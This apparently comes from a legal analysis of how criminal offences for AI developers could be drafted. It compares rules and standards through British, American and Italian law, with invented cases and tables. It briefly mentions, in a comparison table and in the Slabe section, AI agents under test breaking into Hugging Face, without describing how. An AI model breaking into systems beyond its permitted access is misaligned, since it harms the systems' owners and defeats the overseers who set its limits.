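Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that rules and standards had similar effects on compliance when people knew nothing about how others behaved, but different effects once people had information about social norms. This matters for AI because the leading developers publish their safety policies and watch one another closely, so how well a standard works may depend on what the other companies are doing when it takes effect.

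Later experiments with more than 3,000 American workers found that people obeyed an ambiguous rule much less often than a clear one. They also disapproved less of those who bent the rule when it was ambiguous. Seeing someone bend or break the rule reduced compliance, but seeing someone obey it did not increase compliance. If the same is true of AI companies, one developer with a generous reading of "unjustifiable" could make the others less likely to comply, and a careful developer's example would not reverse that.

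*Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2017) examined both people's obedience and the quality of their work. Participants edited a document, and the researchers varied whether the instructions were specific, whether they appealed to good faith and whether anyone monitored the work. Specific instructions improved the work, which the researchers linked to the need for guidance in a task like editing. They had expected specific instructions combined with monitoring to make people more obedient but worsen their work and reduce their trust.

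That result depends on the researchers knowing what a well-edited document looks like. If a legislature chose poor tests, clear instructions might only make developers run those tests more diligently.

No participant in these experiments risked prison, and each made small decisions alone, while a company would consult lawyers, engineers and investors before a release. The experiments are better evidence about how an individual engineer might interpret an instruction than about whether a board of directors would risk breaking the law.

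### Punishing employers for danger

British and American workplace safety laws each combine a standard, in the form of a broad duty to protect people, with a large body of detailed rules. Britain treats a breach of either as a crime, but under the main American statute an employer can break the broad duty without committing a crime.

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their business affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaking this duty is a crime even if nobody gets hurt. The prosecution must prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, but not that it was reckless. The employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Companies face unlimited fines. Individuals, including directors whose consent or neglect contributed to the offence, can go to prison for up to two years.

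British courts have applied this duty where there was only a danger of harm. In 1989 inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in a cooling system at the Science Museum in London. The museum argued that the prosecution had to show that the bacteria had escaped into the air. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that a possibility of danger to the public was enough.

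The House of Lords gave prosecutors more help in *R v Chargot* (2008). A worker had died when his dumper truck tipped over on a farm, and no witness could explain why. The defendants argued that the prosecution had to identify what they had done wrong. The judges held that the prosecution only had to prove that the worker had faced a real risk, which his death helped to show. The defendants then had to show that they had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. The risk had to be material, though, not trivial or fanciful. In the same year, the Court of Appeal quashed a headteacher's conviction over a young child's fatal fall from playground steps, because children face such risks in everyday life.

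Britain's Health and Safety Executive reports that it has recently completed about 200 to 300 prosecutions a year and won more than 90 per cent of them. Courts can evidently apply an open-ended duty routinely. But the figures don't show that courts apply it correctly, because the regulator chooses which cases to bring, many defendants plead guilty, and some prosecutions rely on detailed regulations instead of that duty.

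Most of these cases also involve dangers that employers have known about for decades, such as falls, machinery and moving vehicles. A builder who wants to know what is reasonably practicable can consult official guidance, the approved codes that accompany the Act and many earlier cases. The first AI developer to face a similar charge would have none of these. It would also have to prove that no further precaution was reasonably practicable, which is difficult while researchers are still discovering what the precautions are.

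The American Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. Breaking this general duty carries only civil penalties, but under 29 U.S.C. 666(e) an employer commits a crime if it wilfully violates a specific standard, rule, order or regulation and the violation causes a worker's death. The maximum prison sentence for a first offence is six months.

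In 2010 a killer whale drowned the trainer Dawn Brancheau at SeaWorld in Florida. The government had no specific standard on working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty. A federal appeal court upheld the finding against SeaWorld in 2014, and the penalty for that violation was $7,000. The final ruling did not find that SeaWorld had acted wilfully, but even a wilful breach of the general duty would not have been a crime under the Act.

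Birch would benefit from the same gap, because no listed test covered the danger its engineers had found. Under a statute on the American pattern, Birch could face a civil penalty but not a criminal one, even after thousands of deaths. Under the British pattern, prosecutors could charge the company as soon as they learned of the danger.

The American crime is also rarely prosecuted. Since 1970, fewer than 200 worker deaths have led to a federal criminal prosecution under the Act, according to the trade union federation AFL-CIO. Britain's number is far higher, but the gap doesn't show that precise offences are harder to enforce, because the American offence also requires wilfulness and a death, and prosecutors have little reason to spend years on a case that can bring at most six months in prison. The two countries differ in too many ways for prosecution counts to show which form of law prevents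 more accidents.

### The crime of causing a bank to fail

British law has another open offence for executives who take risks with consequences far beyond their own company. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission recommended making reckless misconduct in running a bank a crime. Parliament responded with section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which came into force in March 2016.

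A senior manager commits the offence by taking a decision that causes the bank to fail, by agreeing to such a decision or by not trying to prevent it. The manager must have known at the time that the decision might cause the bank to fail. Their conduct must also have fallen "far below" what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in that position. The maximum sentence is seven years.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Harm required | Maximum prison sentence |
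|---|---|---|---|
| British general duty | The employer exposed people to a material risk | None | 2 years |
| American workplace offence | The employer wilfully broke a specific standard, rule, order or regulation | A worker's death | 6 months for a first offence |
| British bank-failure offence | The manager knew of the risk and behaved far worse than anyone could reasonably expect | The bank's failure | 7 years |
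| Reckless-risk offence | The developer consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of many deaths | None | For the legislature to decide |

There is no publicly known prosecution for the bank-failure offence, and few British banks have failed since 2016. The offence may deter reckless decisions, but Parliament also made banks hold more capital and gave senior managers individual responsibilities. With so few failures, nobody can separate the effect of the offence from that of the other reforms.

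Even after a bank fails, the offence would be hard to prove. Banks usually collapse after many decisions by many people, often during a wider crisis, and the prosecution would have to show that a particular decision caused the collapse. An AI offence that required a catastrophe would raise a similar problem, because a terrorist might have used several models, as well as textbooks and help from other people. The reckless-risk offence avoids this difficulty because the prosecution only has to prove the danger.

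Of all these examples, the bank-failure offence comes closest to what AI developers would face. It applies to a small number of well-advised executives and concerns rare events that can do enormous damage. After more than ten years, no court has ruled on how bad a decision must be to fall "far below" what is reasonable. British employers have had decades of such rulings because prosecutors bring workplace cases every year, including some in which nobody was hurt. An AI offence drafted as a standard could become clearer in the same way only if prosecutors were willing to bring cases over dangers that had not yet killed anyone.

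## Can one offence combine a precise duty with an open test of danger?

Neither specimen offence handles both Alder and Birch well. Alder is guilty of the listed-tests offence but Birch is not, while the reckless-risk offence could cover Birch but leaves careful developers unsure what it requires. A legislature can also combine the two forms. In *Problems with Rules* (1995), Cass Sunstein described forms between a rule and case-by-case judgement, and ways to soften a rule without abandoning it.

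### Between rules and case-by-case judgement

Sunstein calls a legal command a rule if it settles most or all outcomes before particular cases arise, which is close to Kaplow's definition. He argues that rules do more than save money. People who disagree deeply can often accept the same rule, so officials don't have to reopen the disagreement in every case. A rule applies equally to an official's friends and enemies, and an official who is nervous about a decision can cite the rule to justify it. Rules can also spare people humiliation. If everyone must retire at seventy, nobody has to decide that a particular worker has become incompetent.

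The protection for officials matters most for AI. A regulator who has to tell a celebrated company to postpone a launch is in a stronger position if they can point to an unfinished test than if they can offer only their opinion that the company is being reckless.

Against rules, Sunstein lists the mismatches between a rule and its purpose that Schauer analysed, the way rules become outdated, and the way clear boundaries help people evade them. He adds that rules can lead people to exercise discretion covertly. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court described how, when states made the death penalty mandatory for murder, jurors often refused to convict defendants for whom they thought it too harsh. Prosecutors who considered late filings trivial might similarly stop looking for them without anyone outside their office knowing.

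Sunstein's intermediate forms include presumptions, factors and guidelines. Under a presumption, a court might treat the release of an untested model as reckless unless the developer showed a good reason. A list of factors would set out what the jury should consider, such as the test results, the number of users and the cost of another month's delay, but not how much weight to give each one. Guidelines would advise developers or prosecutors without binding them. Of the three, a presumption gives a developer the most certainty, because it leads to the same result in every ordinary case.

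He also proposes remedies for rules that give the wrong result, such as accepting that officials may sometimes revise a rule as they apply it. A police officer who stops a speeding car and finds a passenger in labour will probably not write a ticket, and few people would want the officer to. With a criminal offence, this remedy can help Alder but cannot extend the offence to Birch, because officials may narrow an offence but not widen it.

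Another remedy is the privately adaptable rule, which fixes a starting point and lets the people it governs work out the rest. Tradable pollution permits are the standard example. The government caps total emissions, and factories that can cut cheaply sell their spare permits to factories that cannot, so no official has to know what each factory's equipment costs. AI developers' costs are just as hard for a legislature to discover, but permits would suit them badly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but nobody can measure a unit of catastrophic risk well enough to sell it. A more modest version might still work, in which the statute lets a developer replace any listed test with one that an independent evaluator has certified as equally demanding.

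### One message for developers and another for prosecutors

Sunstein also discusses "acoustic separation", an idea that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen developed in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). Dan-Cohen imagined a society in which the public and its officials sit in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears conduct rules, which tell people how to behave, and officials hear decision rules, which tell them how to judge what people have done.

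Dan-Cohen used duress as an example. If everybody knew that courts excuse crimes committed under threat, some people would give in to threats too easily. If only judges knew, everyone would have the full reason to resist, and a court could still spare a defendant who had been unable to resist. In real life the public can learn what judges know, but Dan-Cohen argued that some separation exists because most people know only the outline of the law.

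In the AI case, the statute would forbid any release before the developer had filed its results. Prosecutors would have a confidential instruction to ignore delays of less than 72 hours if the results were good. Developers would still aim to file on time, but nobody at Alder would go to prison for filing good results a weekend late.

This seems unlikely to last with a handful of rich companies. Their law firms hire former prosecutors, who would guess the instruction after two or three late filings went unprosecuted. For companies with lawyers good enough to work this out, the real deadline would then be 72 hours after release, while a small developer without such lawyers would still be obeying the stricter one.

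The US Justice Department mostly takes the opposite approach with companies. It publishes its offer of leniency for those that report their own crimes, because the offer only works if companies know about it.

Some leniency does no harm even when everyone knows about it, because nobody can plan to qualify for it. A company cannot arrange to make an honest mistake, or to have a contractor's server fail on the night of a deadline, so sparing companies in these cases would not weaken other companies' incentive to file on time. But a company can build a fixed 72-hour allowance into its launch schedule.

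Secret leniency also raises an objection of principle, which is that voters and legislators cannot judge an offence properly if its real content is in a confidential memo. It does not deprive a defendant of fair notice, since the law is milder in practice than its wording.

### Four ways to divide the work

The remaining combinations are public, and they differ mainly in who works out the content that the statute leaves open.

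| Form of offence | Existing example | Who supplies the content | When the developer learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open duty, with an approved code as evidence | Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | The regulator, after consulting industry | Before acting, if the code covers the danger |
| Breach of a regulator's order | Prohibition notices under the same Act | An inspector, for one company at a time | When the order arrives |
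| Duty to write and follow a safety framework | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both with civil penalties | Mostly the developer | Before acting |
| Breach of a safety duty that creates danger | Article 437-bis of Italy's criminal code | The lawmaker for the duty, a court for the danger | The duty before acting, the danger at trial |

### A code that counts as evidence

Britain's general duty to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" is open-ended, but section 16 of the 1974 Act lets the regulator approve codes of practice that fill in the details. One code covers Legionnaires' disease, the danger in the Science Museum case. Its instructions to whoever controls a building are to assess the risk, appoint a responsible person and write down how they will keep the water safe.

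Ignoring an approved code is not itself a crime, but under section 17, if an employer has ignored a relevant part of a code, the court must treat the point it covers as proved against the employer, unless the employer obeyed the law in some other way. This is a presumption in Sunstein's sense. The regulator must do the work of writing the code, as a legislature would for a schedule, but it can concentrate on common dangers because the general duty covers the rest. It can also update the code with a minister's consent, without a new Act of Parliament.

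An AI code on this model would deal fairly well with both invented companies. Alder would have broken the code, but it could show that a three-day delay in filing good results put nobody at risk. Birch could not use the code as a defence. The British regulator tells employers that following a code is enough on the specific matters it covers, and this code would have covered only English.

An American legislature could not copy section 17 exactly. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The jurors might have thought the defendant had to disprove intent, when the prosecution has to prove it. An American judge could still tell jurors that they may, but need not, treat a breach of the code as evidence of recklessness, though the code would then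 have less force and developers would have less certainty.

A code also suits a recklessness offence less well than it suits the British duty, which does not require proof of recklessness. Breaking the code might help show a "gross deviation" from normal conduct, but it would not show that anyone at the company knew about the danger. Prosecutors could prove that knowledge more easily if the code explained the danger each test addresses and the statute required a named executive to confirm having read the code.

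### When disobeying an order is the crime

British inspectors can also write a rule for a single company. An inspector who believes that an activity risks serious injury can serve a prohibition notice that stops it. Ignoring the notice is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The inspector makes an open judgement about risk, but the prosecutor then has to prove only that the company received the notice and carried on.

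This suits an industry with few companies and fast-changing models. Suppose a tailored order costs the regulator $3 million and one deployment in ten needs one. In the earlier example of 120 decisions over four years, the orders would cost $36 million, compared with $60 million for a general schedule. But the regulator has to examine all 120 deployments to find the 12 that need an order. If each examination costs $0.5 million, the total rises to $96 million, which is more than the schedule but less than the $132 million that the standard adds. The orders would also fit each model better, and nobody would have to predict a jury's verdict.

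Inspectors make mistakes too. In 2013 they found corroded stairways leading to the helideck of a Chevron oil installation in the North Sea and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested and found it strong enough. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal hearing an appeal against a notice could consider such later evidence. But a company normally has to obey a prohibition notice until it wins its appeal. An AI developer could therefore fall several months behind a rival because of a danger that never existed.

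The law must also specify where the company can challenge the order. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), sellers of beef had charged more than the wartime maximum price. The trial court did not let them argue that the price regulation was invalid. The US Supreme Court upheld their convictions because Congress had provided a separate procedure for such challenges and they had not used it. An AI statute could similarly send disputes about a model's danger to a specialist tribunal before release, leaving the jury to decide only whether the developer had disobeyed the order.

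Orders are of little use if the regulator doesn't know about the danger. Birch's engineers had discovered the problem with other languages, but no official knew about it, so no one would have issued an order. A legislature that relied on orders would also need to impose a duty to report dangerous test results promptly, with a serious penalty for hiding them.

### Punishing developers for breaking their own promises

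California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It also forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company has followed its framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

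The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 included an open prohibition on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that removed the open prohibition, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the bill much closer to the Californian law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The amended Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

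A self-written framework is a rule in terms of timing, since the developer knows before it acts what it has promised. The developer pays to work out the content and has the best information for doing so. But it also has a reason to promise very little, because each test it lists adds another way to break the framework.

Criminal penalties would strengthen companies' reason to promise less. Lawyers would replace "will" with "may" in each draft and add "where appropriate". Companies have already weakened important promises, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, without any threat of prison. Birch would not have broken its framework if the framework had promised only English-language tests.

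A legislature can attach criminal penalties to plans that companies write for themselves, as American pipeline law does. Federal regulations require operators to write safety procedures and follow them, and a knowing and wilful breach of the regulations is punishable by up to five years in prison. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of obstructing the investigation and of five violations of the pipeline rules, which concerned how it kept records and assessed threats to its old pipes. The court fined it $3 million. But the pipeline regulations also set many minimum requirements, which an operator cannot escape by writing a short plan. An AI statute would need similar minimums, and developing them would require funding.

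A legislature could avoid much of the problem with a narrower crime, leaving broken promises to civil penalties and reserving prison for executives who lie about keeping them. A jury can compare what a company said with what it did without deciding how safe its model was. Companies could still promise little, but the public would be able to rely on the promises they made.

### Breach plus danger

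The last combination requires both a breach of a safety duty and a resulting danger. The US Clean Water Act has an offence of this kind. Someone who knowingly breaches a pollution permit faces up to three years in prison for a first offence. If they also know that the breach puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the maximum is 15 years.

In an invented example, 100 companies each release an AI system. Of these, 10 break a listed duty, 6 release a dangerous system, and 4 do both. The listed-tests offence would punish 10 companies, including 6 that, like Alder, endangered nobody. Requiring danger as well would remove this over-inclusion and punish only the 4 that did both. The under-inclusion would remain, because both offences miss the 2 companies that, like Birch, released a dangerous system without breaking a listed duty.

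The combination can also save money on legal advice and expert witnesses, but only if the duty is precise. A developer that has plainly met every listed duty cannot be guilty, so it doesn't need to ask a lawyer whether a jury would call its model dangerous. Only companies that have broken a duty face that uncertainty, and only their trials need experts on risk.

### Italy's Article 437-bis

Italy now has an AI offence that combines a precise duty with an open test of danger. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 added Article 437-bis to the criminal code, with effect from 30 September. The government approved a first draft in June and a final version on 4 August.

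According to Rinaldini's analysis of the draft, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the main offence has four parts. The defendant must have been designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system. They must have failed to adopt technical measures suitable for preventing malfunctions or alterations in how the system works, or failed to provide the necessary human oversight. That failure must have created a danger to life, to personal or public safety, or to state security. The defendant must also have acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

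The danger must be concrete, meaning the court must find that it arose in the particular case. A statistical link between missing safeguards and accidents is not enough. The omission must also have caused the danger. The offence would not apply if a developer left out human oversight but the danger came from an unrelated fault that no human overseer could have noticed.

A separate paragraph covers people who tamper with a high-risk system and create the same kinds of danger. The government's explanatory report describes it as a closing provision, meant to prevent gaps when the danger comes from outside manipulation.

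| Conduct | Prison sentence, lower band | Prison sentence, higher band |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional omission | 1 to 5 years | 2 to 8 years |
| Grossly negligent omission (sentence reduced by between a sixth and a third) | 8 months to 4 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months to 6 years 8 months |
| Tampering | 2 to 6 years | 3 to 10 years |

Accounts of the draft and of the final decree differ on which sentencing band covers danger to the general public. Rinaldini puts it in the higher band, together with danger to the state. NT+ Diritto puts it in the lower band and only danger to state security in the higher one. The difference would matter greatly in an AI disaster. If NT+ Diritto is right, an executive who knowingly endangered a whole city would face at most five years in prison, the same maximum as for endangering one patient.

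Intention in Italian law can extend to foreseeing a result and accepting it, which overlaps with recklessness, but courts can be strict about what counts as acceptance. After a fire killed seven workers at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, Italy's highest court ruled in 2014 that the chief executive's conduct was negligence with foresight of the danger, not intentional killing. Gross negligence therefore matters a great deal to the new offence, because it can cover executives who ignored a danger in the hope that nothing would happen, as well as some who never noticed it.

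Companies can be liable too. The fine is between 600 and 1,000 "quotas", each worth between €258 and €1,549, so the maximum is about €1.5 million. Courts can also suspend licences, exclude a company from public contracts and subsidies, or ban its advertising, but this provision does not let them close the whole business. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a company is liable only if one of its senior or junior members committed the crime in its interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or getting a product to market sooner can count as an advantage. An isolated error by an algorithm, or a merely formal breach of the EU's AI Act, does not make the company liable.

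### How precise is the Italian duty?

Accounts of the offence use different words for the measures a developer must adopt. Rinaldini describes them as "suitable" for preventing malfunctions, NT+ Diritto as "laid down" for high-risk systems, and Studio Cataldi's *IA* as "required". A duty to adopt suitable measures is a standard, because a court decides later which measures were suitable. A duty to adopt measures laid down in another law may be a rule, if that law is precise.

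Before the decree became final, Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* treated the duty as a standard, with the judge having discretion over whether the missing measures would have been adequate. It says the judge should ask whether they would have guarded against the general type of malfunction that happened, not the exact sequence of events. This reduces the problem of hindsight, because a developer need not have predicted every step. To decide whether negligence was gross, the judge might draw on cases about doctors and consider the defendant's role, the testing and how new the technology was.

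If the duty is a standard, both the duty and the test of danger are open. A developer then cannot avoid the risk of conviction just by completing a list, so most of the savings on legal advice disappear. The prosecution also has to prove more than under an ordinary risk offence, because it must show both that the precautions were inadequate and that the lack of adequate precautions created the danger.

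Rinaldini approves of limiting the crime to high-risk systems and concrete dangers, but worries about gross negligence as a basis for liability. Safety standards in AI change quickly, and even a diligent company struggles to predict how a complex system will behave. If courts read the offence broadly, they could punish technical mistakes without real fault. Rinaldini argues that this would conflict with the Italian constitution's principle that criminal responsibility is personal, and could drive the most cautious companies out of the market.

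The comparison with doctors supports that concern. The explanatory report takes gross negligence from a 2017 law on medical liability, which also protects doctors who lacked skill in a particular case but followed recognised guidelines suited to the patient. AI developers have far fewer recognised guidelines, so an Italian judge will often have to decide what good practice was as well as how far the defendant fell below it.

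Parliament authorised the new crimes in a law of September 2025. Before the government had drafted them, Maiello (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sulla delega al Governo*, questioned some of the techniques it might use to define them. The final decree addressed one difficulty, the position of organisations that use an AI system but did not build it. Rinaldini reports that the August version has a separate provision for professional users who intentionally fail to provide human oversight.

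### A crime that arrived before its duties

The term "high-risk" comes from the AI Act, which uses it for two groups of systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices and machinery. The second is AI for a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, education, hiring and policing. A system in the second group is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, unless it profiles people.

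The AI Act requires developers of these systems to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, but most of those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Italy's offence therefore came into force 14 months before the first set of duties applies and 22 months before the second.

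The effect of this gap depends on the same wording. An Italian court can already apply an offence of failing to adopt "suitable" measures by deciding what was suitable. But if the offence punishes failure to adopt measures "laid down" for high-risk systems, a defendant can argue that no law had yet laid them down. The Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) places the decree within the AI Act's system of risk classes and duties, which lends that argument some support. The argument would be weakest for products such as medical devices, because older safety laws already require precautions for them.

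It would be odd to imprison somebody in 2026 for omitting a precaution that EU law had expressly given them until the end of 2027 to adopt. The defendant could say that the postponement made the omission look lawful, which bears on both fair notice and gross negligence. A prosecutor could reply that the AI Act's duties show what good practice is even before they bind developers. Rinaldini thinks those duties can be a relevant benchmark for judging a company's safeguards.

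The problem will be smaller but will remain when the duties begin to apply, because many of them are themselves open. The AI Act requires, for example, that oversight be effective and accuracy be "appropriate". European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical details, and their delays were one reason the duties were postponed. A companion decree that adapts other Italian law to the AI Act has been in force since 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, but a national decree cannot supply the missing European standards.

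### What each offence would catch

The Italian offence differs from both specimens in scope as well as form. The table applies all three to the same invented cases and to the Hugging Face break-in. It is based on the assumptions that the listed-tests offence covers only large general-purpose models and that the Italian duty is already enforceable.

| Case | Listed-tests offence | Reckless-risk offence | Article 437-bis |
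|---|---|---|---|
| Alder files good results three days late | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty: no danger |
| Birch releases a general chatbot that helps people make viruses | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty: no high-risk use and no malfunction |
| A developer knowingly omits human oversight from software that ranks emergency calls, endangering a few callers | Not guilty | Not guilty: too few people | Guilty |
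| A developer of power-grid software never notices an obvious fault that endangers a city | Not guilty | Not guilty: no awareness | Guilty if grossly negligent |
| A developer of hiring software does no safety checks | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty: no danger to life or safety |
| An outsider sabotages an AI medical device | Not guilty | Not guilty: too few people | Guilty under the tampering paragraph |
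| AI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty: no high-risk use |

Birch falls outside the Italian offence for two reasons. First, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, so a chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. Second, the technical measures in the draft are meant to prevent malfunctions and alterations, but Birch's model works as its engineers built it, and the danger comes from what users might do with its answers. A prosecutor could argue that human oversight was missing, but would still have to show that the system was high-risk.

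Conversely, the Italian offence covers ordinary dangers that neither specimen covers. A faulty system for ranking emergency calls could kill one person a week without putting a large number at risk at once. The reckless-risk offence is designed to exclude that kind of harm, and a schedule of tests for weapons or hacking would not cover it.

Much of the AI Act's high-risk category involves little threat to life. Rinaldini gives the example of a company that uses AI to filter job applications. The software may be high-risk, but a bad hiring decision rarely puts anybody in physical danger. In practice, the offence will matter mostly for medicine, transport, machinery, utilities and emergency services.

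Italy could extend the offence to catastrophic risks by including the most powerful general-purpose models and covering foreseeable misuse as well as malfunctions. Birch would then be guilty if its safeguards were unsuitable and the release created a concrete danger. But the prosecution would have to prove that danger with the same disputed expert evidence it would need under the reckless-risk offence.

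### Slabe's alternative

Slabe's proposed offence starts from the harm instead of the missing safeguard. It follows a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The AI version replaces fraud with harm above a set threshold and keeps a similar defence.

Slabe prefers this to a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat a company's AI system much like an employee. American companies are already liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. But extending that principle to AI would make a company liable however good its safeguards were, and courts would have to infer a guilty state of mind from the AI's pattern of behaviour. Prosecutors would also have to match what the AI did to an existing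 crime. Slabe's offence avoids these problems because the company is liable for its own failure to prevent the harm. The Italian offence avoids them too, since it punishes a person who left out a safeguard.

The two differ mainly in timing. Italian prosecutors can act after a near miss, such as a power-grid failure that engineers stop in time, whereas Slabe's offence would not apply until the harm had passed the threshold. Slabe's offence has a much wider scope because it would cover any AI system, including one that a company used only internally, so it could apply to the Hugging Face break-in if the threshold were low enough. It would punish only companies, while the Italian law can send individuals to prison.

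The burden of proof also differs. Italian prosecutors must prove that the safeguards were inadequate, although the company holds most of the evidence. Slabe would put that burden on the company, and calls the result a negligence offence with the burden reversed. An American legislature has some room to do this. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a defendant to prove a defence, as long as the prosecution proved every element of the crime. But a legislature cannot relabel any element it likes as a defence under *Patterson*, so a court might still look closely at an offence that puts the whole question of fault on the defendant.

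Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the offence will change what companies do before anything goes wrong. That depends on companies knowing which precautions are reasonable. For the fraud offence, the British government published guidance ten months before the law took effect, and an AI version would need something similar. Even with good guidance, prosecutors could not use the offence against Birch before its model had hurt anyone.
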